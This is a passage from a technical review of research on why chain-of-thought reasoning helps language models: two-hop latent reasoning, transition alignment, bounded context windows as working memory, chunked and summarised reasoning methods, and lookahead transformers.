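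Local data also made training more efficient. The researchers trained another model on fully observed data, with no pairs held out, so that it could learn every relationship directly. After local training on about 200 million tokens, free generation reached an accuracy that the fully observed model needed about 650 million tokens to match. With still more training, the fully observed model's direct answers became more accurate than free generation. Reasoning also required more computation to answer each question. Its error was higher than that of direct prediction with only one or two chains per question, and it needed more than three to achieve a lower error.

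### Whether a model finds the right steps

Free generation succeeded in these nets, but other experiments suggest that finding the route can be the hard part. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers on fragments of longer chains. Each letter in a chain had a number, and a fixed addition or subtraction gave the next letter's number. For example, if A is 100 and the rule from A to B is to add 1, then B is 101. The training texts mixed fragments of two to six letters with unrelated letters, and the test required complete chains of five, ten or fifteen letters.

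Without a worked example in the prompt, the models calculated the correct next number when the preceding steps were correct, but almost never produced the right sequence of letters. A single example of a complete chain sharply improved their results, although no complete chain had appeared in training. More examples didn't help further and sometimes made the results worse. The models began to connect the training fragments into complete chains when the fragments were at least about 30% as long as the full chain, for instance three letters out of ten.

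In this test, Yin and Wang counted an answer as correct only if it contained every letter and number in order. This was stricter than the Bayes net test, where a chain could include irrelevant variables as long as it passed through enough relevant ones.

The distinction between knowing the steps and knowing their order also helps reconcile two other results that seem to conflict. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) presents a theory in which a model trained only on simple steps can solve combinations it has never seen. For example, a model that has learned to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add can work out 4 × 23 as 4 × 2 × 10 + 4 × 3. But the theory supplies the rule that generates these subquestions. In the experiments of *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), models had to learn from the training data how to proceed. They did well on problems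 with the number of steps covered in training and failed when the number of steps differed.

### When all steps follow the same rule

A model can also learn how to proceed from examples in its prompt. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) analyses how many examples this takes. It treats a task as $T$ steps, each of which changes a state according to a transition rule, a table of probabilities for the next state given the current one. An example shows only the first and last states unless it includes a chain of thought, which adds every state in between. In the theory, the model counts which state followed which and predicts the most frequent successor.

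If every step follows the same rule, an example with $T$ steps provides $T$ observations of that rule. Wang and colleagues call this transition alignment. Up to constants, and omitting a second term that also shrinks as $T$ grows, the numbers of examples needed are

$$n_{\text{direct}} \sim \frac{\log(k/\delta)}{\mu_{\min}\,\Delta_Q^2}, \qquad n_{\text{same rule}} \sim \frac{\log(k/\delta)}{T\,\pi_{\min}\,\Delta_P^2\, r}, \qquad n_{\text{different rules}} \sim \frac{\log(Tk/\delta)}{q_{\min}\,\Delta^2}$$

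Here $k$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. $\mu_{\min}$, $\pi_{\min}$ and $q_{\min}$ describe how often the rarest state comes up, and $r$ is a correction that approaches 1 for long chains. The margins $\Delta_Q$, $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta$ measure the gap between the most likely next state and the second most likely. $\Delta_Q$ is the margin for the whole task, and the other two are for single steps.

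Noise makes chains more useful because it reduces the margin more over two steps than over one. With two states and a rule that keeps the present state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2, the margin for one step is 0.6. After two steps the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32, so the margin is 0.36. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so learning the single step takes about 2.8 times fewer examples. Seeing the rule twice in each example roughly halves the number again.

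If the steps follow different rules, the observations no longer accumulate, and the $1/T$ saving disappears. Chains can still help when single steps have much larger margins than the whole task, but larger margins are not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues give a pair of rules for which the whole task has a margin of 0.28 and the weakest step has a margin of 0.2.

These predictions were tested with DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on made-up two-step tasks. For example, a rule might add 1 to a number with probability 0.8 and otherwise subtract 2. The prompt contained between 8 and 60 examples. Chains of thought helped more when both steps used the same rule, and when the rules differed, the benefit vanished for some numbers of examples. More noise increased the advantage of chains. In modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, chains also helped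 more when every step added the same number.

The researchers also asked Llama 3 8B questions such as which city is the third largest in the second-largest US state, with the rankings supplied in the prompt. Chains of thought improved accuracy in every case, but more when both rankings used the same criterion, either population or area. The synthetic tasks had only two steps, so they do not show whether the saving keeps growing with longer chains.

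*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a different statistical model. On average, examples with intermediate steps are at least as good as examples without them, but they can be worse on a particular task if the steps are not informative enough.

Transition alignment concerns how quickly a model can learn a procedure from examples, and is separate from locality in training. The bakery question lacks alignment because it uses two different relations, ownership and place of birth. A model that learned both relations in training can still benefit from a chain of thought, because it does not have to infer them from the prompt.

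### Two-hop questions in large language models

Questions like the one about the bakery are called two-hop questions because answering them requires two facts in succession. They can test locality in large models, but ordinary trivia can give misleading results. A model might answer a two-hop question directly because a web page in its training data contained both facts, or even the answer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem with invented facts. They further trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and always put the two facts in separate documents. For 450 such trios of two people and a city, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, so the models could learn to answer such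 questions. For another 243 trios, it included only the single facts.

All four models did well with a chain of thought on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. Without one, they did no better than chance, although they had learned the individual facts. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss on the correct answer was about the same as on a random answer from the test set. When both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions directly. This closely matches the Bayes net results, where direct answers worked for variables that had appeared together and connecting the rest required reasoning.

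The order in which layers store the facts does not seem to explain the failure. The model does have to retrieve the first fact in an earlier layer than the one that looks up the second. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and direct accuracy would be around 50%. Accuracy also did not improve when Balesni and colleagues forced the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones.

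Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, give a more detailed explanation, based on eight-layer transformers they trained from scratch. The models learned all the single facts and saw two-hop questions about some of them. After training, the models could answer new two-hop questions directly, but only if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. Otherwise accuracy stayed near chance. The lower layers correctly found the intermediate entity, the equivalent of Hay, but the upper layers could not use it to look up another fact. They had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, because single facts require nothing more. A chain of thought avoids this problem by writing the name down, which lets the lower layers process it like any other word in a question.

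This may also explain a partial success in Balesni and colleagues' study. When only the first fact was invented and the second was ordinary knowledge, such as who created the programming language Scala, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of two-hop questions without a chain of thought. Ordinary facts may well have served as second hops somewhere in the original training data. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference.

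Models can therefore learn to answer directly, but this takes many parameters and a lot of training data. Among models trained for *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only those with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on a simple two-hop question about birth years. Most of the others were close to guessing. Even the largest models lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of background text preceded the question.

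Connecting facts without a chain of thought is hard partly because relations can combine in so many ways. With 16 relations, such as "owner of" and "birthplace of", there are 16 kinds of one-hop question but 65,536 kinds of four-hop question. According to the theory in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a model that answers directly needs either a very wide layer or internal representations that grow with the number of kinds of question. With a chain of thought, a single layer is enough for any number of hops, and the representations grow only slightly with each additional hop. In small experiments, models using a chain of thought answered four-hop questions over 16 relations almost perfectly, while direct answers quickly got worse as the number of relations or hops grew.

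Larger and newer models have narrowed the gap. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The facts were real but so unrelated that a document was unlikely to contain both. Answering directly, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions right. Adding irrelevant counting after the question raised these scores to 60% and 34%. GPT-4 got only 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance with four hops. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of all the questions correctly. The Gemini figures are less certain because its reasoning cannot officially be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the results.

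Models also combine facts much more easily when the facts are in the context window than when they are only in the weights. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched off reasoning in 15 models with public weights and tested them on chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. Their detailed results cover DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, these models answered every two-hop question correctly. From memory, they answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, although they knew each fact separately. A chain of thought helps by moving remembered facts into the window.

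Models can fail to connect facts even when the facts are in the context window. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points. The three groups of models were right at least 99% of the time when asked for a neighbour of a given point, but only 9–40% of the time when asked for a point exactly two connections away.

### From artificial networks to real text

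Real documents differ from the samples in the Bayes-net experiment in ways that could make reasoning either more or less useful. Many real facts are certain, while the artificial ones were only probable. The bakery has one owner, so one correct chain of reasoning is enough, without averaging over ten. But the experiment used pairs of variables chosen for their unusually strong connections. When the connection between two things is weak, the overall rate is already a good answer. Real text also mixes all three of the experiment's conditions, since some documents cover nearly everything relevant to a question and others bring together barely related things.

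*The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) provides some evidence from actual reasoning texts. It compares solutions to competition mathematics problems with the solutions in a training set, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The closest match scored 0.760 on average for whole solutions and 0.935 for single steps. This suggests that models build new solutions largely from familiar steps. The comparison somewhat favors this view, because a training set contains many more steps than solutions and so offers more chances of a close match.

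A practical test in the same study is more persuasive. The researchers had several correct solutions to each training problem and chose one to train a 32-billion-parameter model on. When they chose the solution whose steps were most predictable for the model given only the problem and the few steps before each one, the trained model averaged 72.6% on mathematics tests. Choosing the solution that was most predictable as a whole gave 63.2%, slightly worse than choosing at random. Short-range connections therefore seem to matter for learning from real reasoning texts too, although this experiment tested how to select training data and did not measure a reasoning gap.

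Here too, each step needs to be reliable. In *Omanic* (2026), models that had answered every component question correctly still answered only about 60% of the multi-hop questions directly, so chains of thought have considerable room to help. But chains did not make up for component facts that the models lacked, and errors still became more frequent towards the end of a chain. If the model never learned who owns the bakery, it can write down a plausible but wrong name and then correctly state where that person was born.

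## Reasoning for longer than the window

A model that keeps its whole chain of thought in the context window eventually runs out of room, but it soon stops needing much of what it writes. Someone adding up a long column of figures needs only the current total and the next figure, and can forget the earlier totals. A model that dropped its old steps in the same way could continue reasoning indefinitely, and its window would limit only how much information it can use at once.

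### Window length as working memory

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved a theorem to this effect for transformers with a fixed number of parameters, each stored with fixed precision. These transformers can write any number of tokens before answering, but each new token can depend only on the most recent $s$ tokens. Li and Wang compare them with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape of cells, reading and rewriting one cell at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Its memory is the number of cells it uses.

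Both the window and the memory may grow with the length $n$ of the input. Let $\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)]$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that such transformers can solve with a window of $s(n)$ tokens, and $\mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)]$ the set that Turing machines can solve with $s(n)$ cells, in both cases up to a constant factor. Then

$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)] \qquad \text{for } s(n) \ge n$$

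This relation does not involve running time. Most earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation required a window as long as the whole computation, which is a much stronger requirement. For example, in the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player pushes crates around a warehouse, a solver has to remember little more than where the crates are now, but computer scientists believe that some puzzles take an enormous number of steps to solve.

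The easier half of the proof shows that a window of $s(n)$ tokens provides no more than $s(n)$ cells' worth of memory. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by keeping the last $s(n)$ tokens on its tape and using about as much tape again for the arithmetic that computes the next token. It then adds that token, erases the oldest one and clears its workspace. Because the machine reuses the same cells at every step, a longer chain of thought doesn't require more tape.

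In the other half of the proof, the transformer has to imitate the Turing machine. This is harder because a transformer cannot change a token once it has written it. It can only add tokens at one end of the window while old ones drop out at the other. A queue works the same way, so the proof uses a Post machine, a simple model of a computer whose memory is a queue. The machine removes the symbol at the front, looks up a rule and adds a symbol at the back. To change a symbol in the middle, it moves symbols from front to back until it reaches the right one, then adds the new symbol in its place.

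Li and Wang's transformer needs only one layer and one attention head to simulate a Turing machine. Each token records a symbol and the machine's current state. To produce the next token, the attention head fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window, the newest token supplies the state, and the rest of the layer looks up the rule for that symbol and state. Since one step of the Turing machine may require a full cycle through the queue, the transformer generates on the order of $t(n) \cdot s(n)$ tokens to simulate $t(n)$ steps.

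### A 20-bit counter

Suppose a model has to count in binary from 0 to 1,048,575, writing each number as 20 one-bit tokens followed by a marker token. There are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 numbers at 21 tokens each, so the full chain of thought is about 22 million tokens long. A model that kept the whole chain in a million-token window would run out of room after about 48,000 numbers, less than 5% of the total.

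A queue needs a window of only 21 tokens. The model writes the lowest bit of each number first, and every new bit depends on the bit 21 tokens earlier and on a carry, which starts at 1 after each marker:

- If the carry is 1 and the old bit is 0, the model writes 1 and sets the carry to 0.
- If the carry is 1 and the old bit is 1, it writes 0 and keeps the carry.
- If the carry is 0, it copies the old bit.

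In a three-bit version, with the lowest bit first, the rules turn 110 (three) into 001 (four). The model stops when a carry runs past the last bit. Each step depends only on the oldest token in the window and the carry, which the model can record as part of the newest token.

Each additional bit uses one more token of the window and doubles the length of the count. The length is still finite, because a model that always makes the same choice given the same window contents will start repeating itself once those contents recur. With $V$ different tokens in the vocabulary, a window of $s$ tokens has $V^s$ possible contents, a limit that no practical computation will reach.

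### The text still has to fit

The condition $s(n) \ge n$ means that the window must be large enough for the whole input. Li and Wang include it because a transformer with a shorter window could not read everything it was given. Writing can therefore replace working memory but not access to the text. A model can count to a million in a tiny window because the rules and the current number are all it needs. If the chat software has dropped the message with the locker code, the model has no way under the theorem to recover it.

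The theorem also lets the window grow with the input, but a real model's window is fixed. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that results of this kind describe a family of models, one for each input length. In Li and Wang's construction, for example, each longer window needs a different positional encoding, although all other parameters stay the same. Cui and colleagues show that the power of a system built on a single model with a fixed window depends on how the surrounding software handles text that does not fit.

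If the software replaces older text with a summary of limited length, the system's memory stays the same size however long the input is. That is enough to determine whether a book contains an even number of commas, which takes only one bit, but not whether the second half of an arbitrarily long text is an exact copy of the first. If the software instead stores the entire sequence outside the window, moves the window along it and adds each new token to the end, the memory grows in proportion to the input. External storage can remove the memory limit, though as Cui and colleagues note, software that can run arbitrary programs can compute anything even if the model contributes nothing.

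All these results are about what a model could do with suitable weights. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights, and the tokens in Li and Wang's construction are a machine's symbols, not sentences.

### Fewer written tokens for the same memory

Using on the order of $t \cdot s$ tokens is impractical for large memories. With 100,000 cells, a single machine step could take on the order of 100,000 tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, December 2025) reduced this number by using many queues of increasing size. The shortest queues hold the cells near the machine's current position and take few tokens to cycle through. The machine only occasionally has to move a block of cells to or from a longer queue.

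The overhead per step falls from $s$ to $s^{6k/K}$, where $k$ is the number of tapes and $K$ is the model's total number of attention heads. With two tapes and a $K$ of 6,000, within the range Li and Wang give for modern language models, the exponent is 0.002. For a memory of a million cells ($s = 10^6$), the overhead is a factor of about 1.03 instead of a million, ignoring constants.

Zhou and Lu (2026) showed in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that a transformer can write fewer tokens by doing more hidden computation. Their transformer applies the same layer to its hidden states $L$ times before writing each token, and each pass carries out one step of the queue machine. This divides both the window and the number of written tokens by $L$.

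| Construction | Window | Written tokens for $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping every step | $n + t$ | $t$ |
| One queue (Li and Wang) | $s$ | $t \cdot s$ |
| Many queues (Li and Wang) | $s$ | $t \cdot s^c$, with $c$ as small as desired |
| Many queues and $L$ loops (Zhou and Lu) | $s/L$ | $t \cdot s^c / L$, with $L$ at most of order $s^c$ |

The loops do not reduce the memory needed. With 10,000 cells and 100 loops per token, the window shrinks to the order of 100 positions, but the model has to store a separate set of hidden states for each loop at each position, which again comes to about 10,000 sets. The number of passes through the layer also stays the same. Zhou and Lu assume that the stored hidden states already contain the input, and they do not count the computation needed to put it there. Because of the loops, the length of a visible chain of thought may not show how much step-by-step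 work a model has done.

### Delethink: thinking in chunks

A practical test of the idea has to use a trained model and reasoning in ordinary language. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, using a method called Delethink. The title refers to Markov processes, in which the past affects the future only through the present state. In Delethink, that state is a short piece of the model's own text.

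1. The model reads the question and writes up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. If it has finished its answer, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the software deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens.
4. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the process returns to step 2.

With at most five chunks, the model can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens, but its context never holds more than the question and about 8,000 tokens of reasoning. Delethink also discards the hidden states at each reset, so the model has to process the last 4,000 tokens again, and anything it will need later must be in the text it carries over. An ordinary sliding window is less strict, because the hidden states of recent tokens can still contain information from text that has dropped out.

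The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They started with R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that already wrote long chains of thought, and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In each of the 1,000 training steps, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the budget and 0 otherwise. The model was not told what to carry over, so it had to learn to write down, towards the end of each chunk, what it would need later. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model with ordinary chains of thought, once with a limit of 24,000 tokens and once with a limit of 8,000.

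Delethink scored somewhat higher than the ordinary 24,000-token model on three mathematics competitions, and matched or slightly exceeded it on graduate-level science questions and programming. The 8,000-token model trailed Delethink by 5.5%, so the later chunks improved Delethink's results.

The difference was larger beyond the training length. When the researchers allowed more thinking, the ordinary model stopped improving at around its training limit, while the Delethink model continued to improve up to 128,000 tokens. It solved some problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens. Part of this advantage may arise because the model's context holds only a few thousand tokens of its reasoning at a time. The context therefore doesn't show how long the model has been reasoning, so the model may be less likely to stop. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar result with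 smaller chunks. After another 150 training steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the model reached 49% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens, more than four times what fit in its context at once.

Chunks also reduce computation, because each token attends to a limited number of earlier ones. If the reasoning doubles in length, the computation for attention doubles instead of quadrupling. The researchers estimated that training a model to think for about 94,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on a single Nvidia H100 chip with ordinary chains and seven months with Delethink. The savings are small at shorter lengths, since the model has to reread the carried text after every reset. With a 24,000-token budget, a training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 with ordinary chains.

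Performance depends on how much text is carried from one chunk to the next. Chunks of 4,000 tokens, with 2,000 carried over, worked almost as well as chunks of 8,000. Chunks of 2,000, with 1,000 carried over, did clearly worse, though the model still outperformed its untrained version.

Larger models could reason in chunks without being trained to. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B-A3B kept most or all of their usual accuracy. On one set of science questions, GPT-OSS solved 161 in chunks and 159 with its full reasoning in view, and Qwen3 solved 138 either way. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, both were less accurate. Much of these models' reasoning therefore seems to build on recent text.

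*Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports weaker results for Delethink without training. The paper's own multi-round reasoning method beat it at every token budget when both used the same 4-billion-parameter model. Delethink did worse partly because it stopped once it had an answer, and partly because a prompt that begins in the middle of a thought is unfamiliar to a model. The paper also suggests that the last few thousand tokens of a failed attempt may not contain enough information for the model to make further progress.

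### Summaries instead of the last few thousand tokens

The end of a chunk may contain a dead end, while an important result is further back. *InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model reason for a while, summarise its progress and start again with only the question and the summary. Each new summary replaces the previous one, until the model gives an answer instead of another summary.

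To teach models this habit, the researchers took 220,000 mathematics solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and divided them at sentence or paragraph breaks into segments of up to 4,000 tokens. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the summaries, with access to all the preceding segments. This produced 333,000 training examples, each covering one round. The researchers then trained several models on these examples and, for comparison, the same models on the original solutions.

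With InftyThink, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 32.9% to 44.0% on AIME 2024 and from 43.9% to 53.0% on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond. On MATH500, an easier set of mathematics problems, it improved from 89.5% to 91.3%. The benefit was smaller for larger models. Qwen2.5-32B gained 4.7 points on the science questions but lost half a point on MATH500. The 7-billion-parameter model also wrote about 13% more tokens with InftyThink, so some of its gain may come from longer reasoning.

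Segment length had a modest effect. On AIME 2024, segments of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens gave 38.3%, 44.0% and 39.3%, all better than uninterrupted reasoning. Training seems to matter more. When Yan and colleagues prompted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to continue from summaries without training it to do so, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 34.7% to between 26.8% and 31.9%, depending on which model wrote the summaries. After training, it scored 35.5%. *InftyThink+* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to the training.

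According to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), a summary is an adequate state only if the same things are likely to happen next after every history that leads to it. Suppose that in one attempt a model has shown that $x$ cannot be 3, and in another it has not yet tried 3. If both summaries read "checking small values of $x$", the model cannot tell whether it still needs to try 3. Summaries of a conversation must meet the same requirement of sufficiency, but here the model can sometimes work out the lost result again from the question.

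### Answering from the thought alone

Delethink and InftyThink keep the question in the context throughout, but *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) removes it for the final step. The model reads the question, writes a chain of thought of limited length, and then has to predict the answer from that chain alone.

They mainly wanted to make the model's answer depend on its written reasoning, since models sometimes give the same answer even after their chain of thought is altered. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward the more its chain of thought raised the probability of the correct answer compared with one from the untrained model. A control model had similar training but, unlike the main model, could see the question when it answered.

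| Test | Before training | Question and thought | Thought only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding lists of numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP, short word problems | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU, questions from many subjects | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Scores fell by an average of 3.6 points when the question was no longer in the window, with most of the drop on MMLU. Before training, the model answered the addition problems by listing the numbers and then giving a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time and wrote down each running total, which is the kind of state a queue machine would keep.

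When Viteri and colleagues deleted or changed parts of the chain of thought, the thought-only model lost more confidence in the correct answer than the control did, so it relied more on what it had written. Other models, even the much older GPT-2, could also use the chains, which suggests that the chains contained ordinary reasoning rather than a code only the original model could read. But the model saw the question while it was thinking, and on these tests the chain could be long enough to repeat the relevant parts. The experiment shows that a short text can contain the information the answer depends on.

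### Do models with longer windows reason better?

*Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the ability to handle long inputs matters even for short questions. This suggests that a short window and good notes are not enough.

Their first comparison is weak. Four public models with windows of 128,000 tokens averaged 49.5% on AIME problems, compared with 43.3% for four with windows of 32,000. All eight derive from the same base model, but different teams trained them on different data, and scores in the 128,000-token group range from 14.7% to 74.7%. Without its best model, that group would average 41.0%, below the 32,000-token group.

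A second experiment controls for the training data. The researchers made versions of Llama 3 8B, which has a window of 8,000 tokens, by multiplying a setting that governs how the model encodes positions. The versions differed in how well they could find a fact in 32,000 tokens of text. The researchers then trained two copies of each version, one on short mathematics solutions and one on long ones, using the same solutions for every version, and averaged the results on MATH500.

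| Multiplier | Retrieval score | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24.4% | 54.8% | 12,089 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 20.4% | 57.0% | 9,498 |
| 8 | 58.3 | 19.0% | 57.7% | 9,075 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 17.3% | 59.4% | 9,059 |
| 32 | 58.9 | 15.2% | 57.9% | 9,007 |
| 64 | 35.0 | 14.2% | 57.8% | 9,092 |

The version that was best at retrieval was also best at mathematics after training. Similar changes helped on science and programming questions and with the larger model Phi-4. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.3% on a set of short science and mathematics questions. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that long-context ability benefits reasoning in general.

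Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that the unmodified model had too little usable context for its own answers. It could use only about 9,000 tokens, but its answers averaged 12,000, so it often could not use earlier parts of its reasoning. With a multiplier of 4, it could use about 21,000 tokens, which was enough for its answers. This change accounts for nearly half of the total gain, although retrieval at 32,000 tokens hardly improved. The explanation can apply even when the question is short, because the chain of thought can still be long. The remaining gain of 2.4 points is harder to explain this way.

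The largest improvement in the study probably also came from having more room to reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose window is only 4,000 tokens, went from 15.0% to 26.7% on AIME problems when the researchers changed the position setting before training. Its average answer grew from about 6,900 to 16,200 tokens. Merging in part of a model with a million-token window raised accuracy to 28.0% and the average answer to 21,600 tokens, so the longer-window versions also did much more reasoning.

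These findings are compatible with Delethink and InftyThink, because a model that writes one uninterrupted chain of thought needs a window that can hold it. Yan and colleagues also tried stretching the position encoding, but it helped less than summaries did. Neither study tested whether better long-context ability still helps when every model reasons in short chunks. That test would help distinguish the benefit of more room from a more general benefit. Yang and colleagues also caution that they studied small models and did not use reinforcement learning.

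### Tasks that should defeat a small state

Competition mathematics suits chunked reasoning because the question is short enough to repeat in every chunk and the useful results so far usually fit in a few lines. According to the theorem, the method should fail when the question does not fit in a chunk or when the work needs more memory than the text carried between chunks provides.

Searching a long document is an example of the first kind, and Aghajohari and colleagues say their approach could never work for it. Comparing two long contracts is another example. A system that reads one contract, keeps a page of notes and then reads the other will miss differences that the notes do not cover. To compare the contracts clause by clause, it would have to go back to both texts.

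Other tasks start from a short question but accumulate a lot of material. Someone exploring a maze can follow one path at a time and remember only that path, or keep a potentially long list of every junction still to be explored. The first method can take more steps but needs less memory, so it suits a model with a small state. Some tasks have no low-memory method. Keeping an inventory of thousands of items up to date requires a record of every item, and models often fail to track changes even when they can see the full text.

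Crosswords provide a direct test, because each new word has to fit those already in the grid. Aghajohari and colleagues chose them to make Delethink fail, and gave them to GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B-A3B without further training. On 7 by 7 grids, both models did about as well in chunks as with their full reasoning in view. On 14 by 14 grids they did worse, although they still solved some of the puzzles. A grid of that size contains at most 196 letters, so a compact copy would fit easily into several thousand tokens. Candidates for unfinished entries take up more space, but the models may also have failed because they did not copy out the grid before each reset. Training might correct that, but it would not help with a task that needs more information than the state can hold.

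## Examining possible continuations before choosing the next token

A language model normally commits to each token before it has produced any of the text that follows. A token that fits the preceding text can still rule out a good continuation, and this may become clear only once later text is generated. A poet who wants to end a line with "tower", for example, has to choose the earlier words so that they lead there. Lookahead lets the model work out some of the later text before it chooses the next token.

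Like any other form of thinking, this can reduce only the excess loss, but in some tasks the excess is large.

### Quick to check, slow to predict

In a satisfiability problem, one has to choose a value of 0 or 1 for each variable so as to meet a list of conditions called clauses. A clause might require, for example, that $a$ is 1 or $b$ is 0. Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, turned such problems into sources of text. Each text is a string of bits that gives every variable a value, and its probability depends on $E(x)$, the number of clauses it violates:

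$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers set $T$ to 2/3, which makes a string about 4.5 times less likely for each clause it violates.

It is easy to compare two complete strings by counting the clauses that each one violates. Predicting the next bit is much harder, because it requires a sum over every way of completing the string:

$$p(x_{t+1}{=}1 \mid x_1 \dots x_t) = \frac{\sum_{\text{completions with } x_{t+1}=1} e^{-E(x)/T}}{\sum_{\text{all completions}} e^{-E(x)/T}}$$

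The number of completions doubles with each remaining variable. A problem with 15 variables has 32,768 possible strings, and one with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$.

Suppose there are only two clauses, "$a$ is 1 or $b$ is 1" and "$a$ is 1 or $b$ is 0". Whatever $b$ is, both clauses hold if $a$ is 1 and one fails if $a$ is 0. Trying both values of $b$ shows that $a$ should be 1 with probability 0.82, although neither clause mentions $a$ without $b$. With dozens of overlapping clauses, there may be no such shortcut.

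Du and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lin and others that even approximating the next-token probabilities is NP-hard for some sources of this kind. Under standard assumptions, a model that predicts these probabilities well must either take an impractical amount of time to plan when it chooses a token or be impractically large, with the results of planning stored in its weights. Sampling a few possible continuations cannot remove this difficulty in the worst case, but it might help in typical cases.

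### The lookahead transformer

Du and colleagues designed a transformer that examines sampled futures before every token it predicts, both in training and in use:

1. An ordinary transformer, trained beforehand, samples five continuations of five tokens each.
2. The lower layers process the text together with each continuation separately.
3. One or two further layers let the text and all the continuations attend to one another in both directions.
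4. The model predicts the next token from the resulting hidden state at the last position of the real text.

For the main test, the researchers generated 50 random formulas with 15 variables and 64 clauses of three variables each. This ratio of clauses to variables is close to the point where random problems switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable, and where solvers tend to be slowest. The researchers trained separate small models for each formula. The models were not given the formula and had to learn its effects from example strings. In the test, the models received the first five bits of a string, in combinations that were not in the training data, and predicted the other ten.

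| Model | Loss per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ordinary layers | 0.489 | 87.5% |
| 4 ordinary layers | 0.486 | 87.8% |
| 5 ordinary layers | 0.476 | 88.6% |
| 3 ordinary layers + 1 lookahead layer | 0.476 | 88.9% |
| 3 ordinary layers + 2 lookahead layers | 0.476 | 88.9% |

One lookahead layer helped as much as two ordinary layers, and a second lookahead layer added nothing. The pattern was similar on two language tasks. In one, models filled in missing letters, for instance turning "d-s--e-a-c-" into "discrepancy". In the other, they produced inflected forms of words in 52 languages.

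The comparison is fair on parameters but not on computation, since lookahead made the model 60 times slower. The formulas were also small enough for the researchers to calculate every probability by brute force, so the experiment shows that lookahead can improve a small network, but not that it makes intractable problems manageable.

### Replacing the futures with random ones

Unlike an ordinary model, the lookahead model has access to possible continuations and 25 extra positions in which to compute. To separate the effects of these two differences, Du and colleagues increased the sampling randomness until the continuations were essentially random strings.

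Accuracy fell only slightly in the satisfiability and letter tasks, but sharply in the inflection task. Using fewer or shorter continuations generally made the models slightly worse, but they still matched or beat ordinary models with more parameters.

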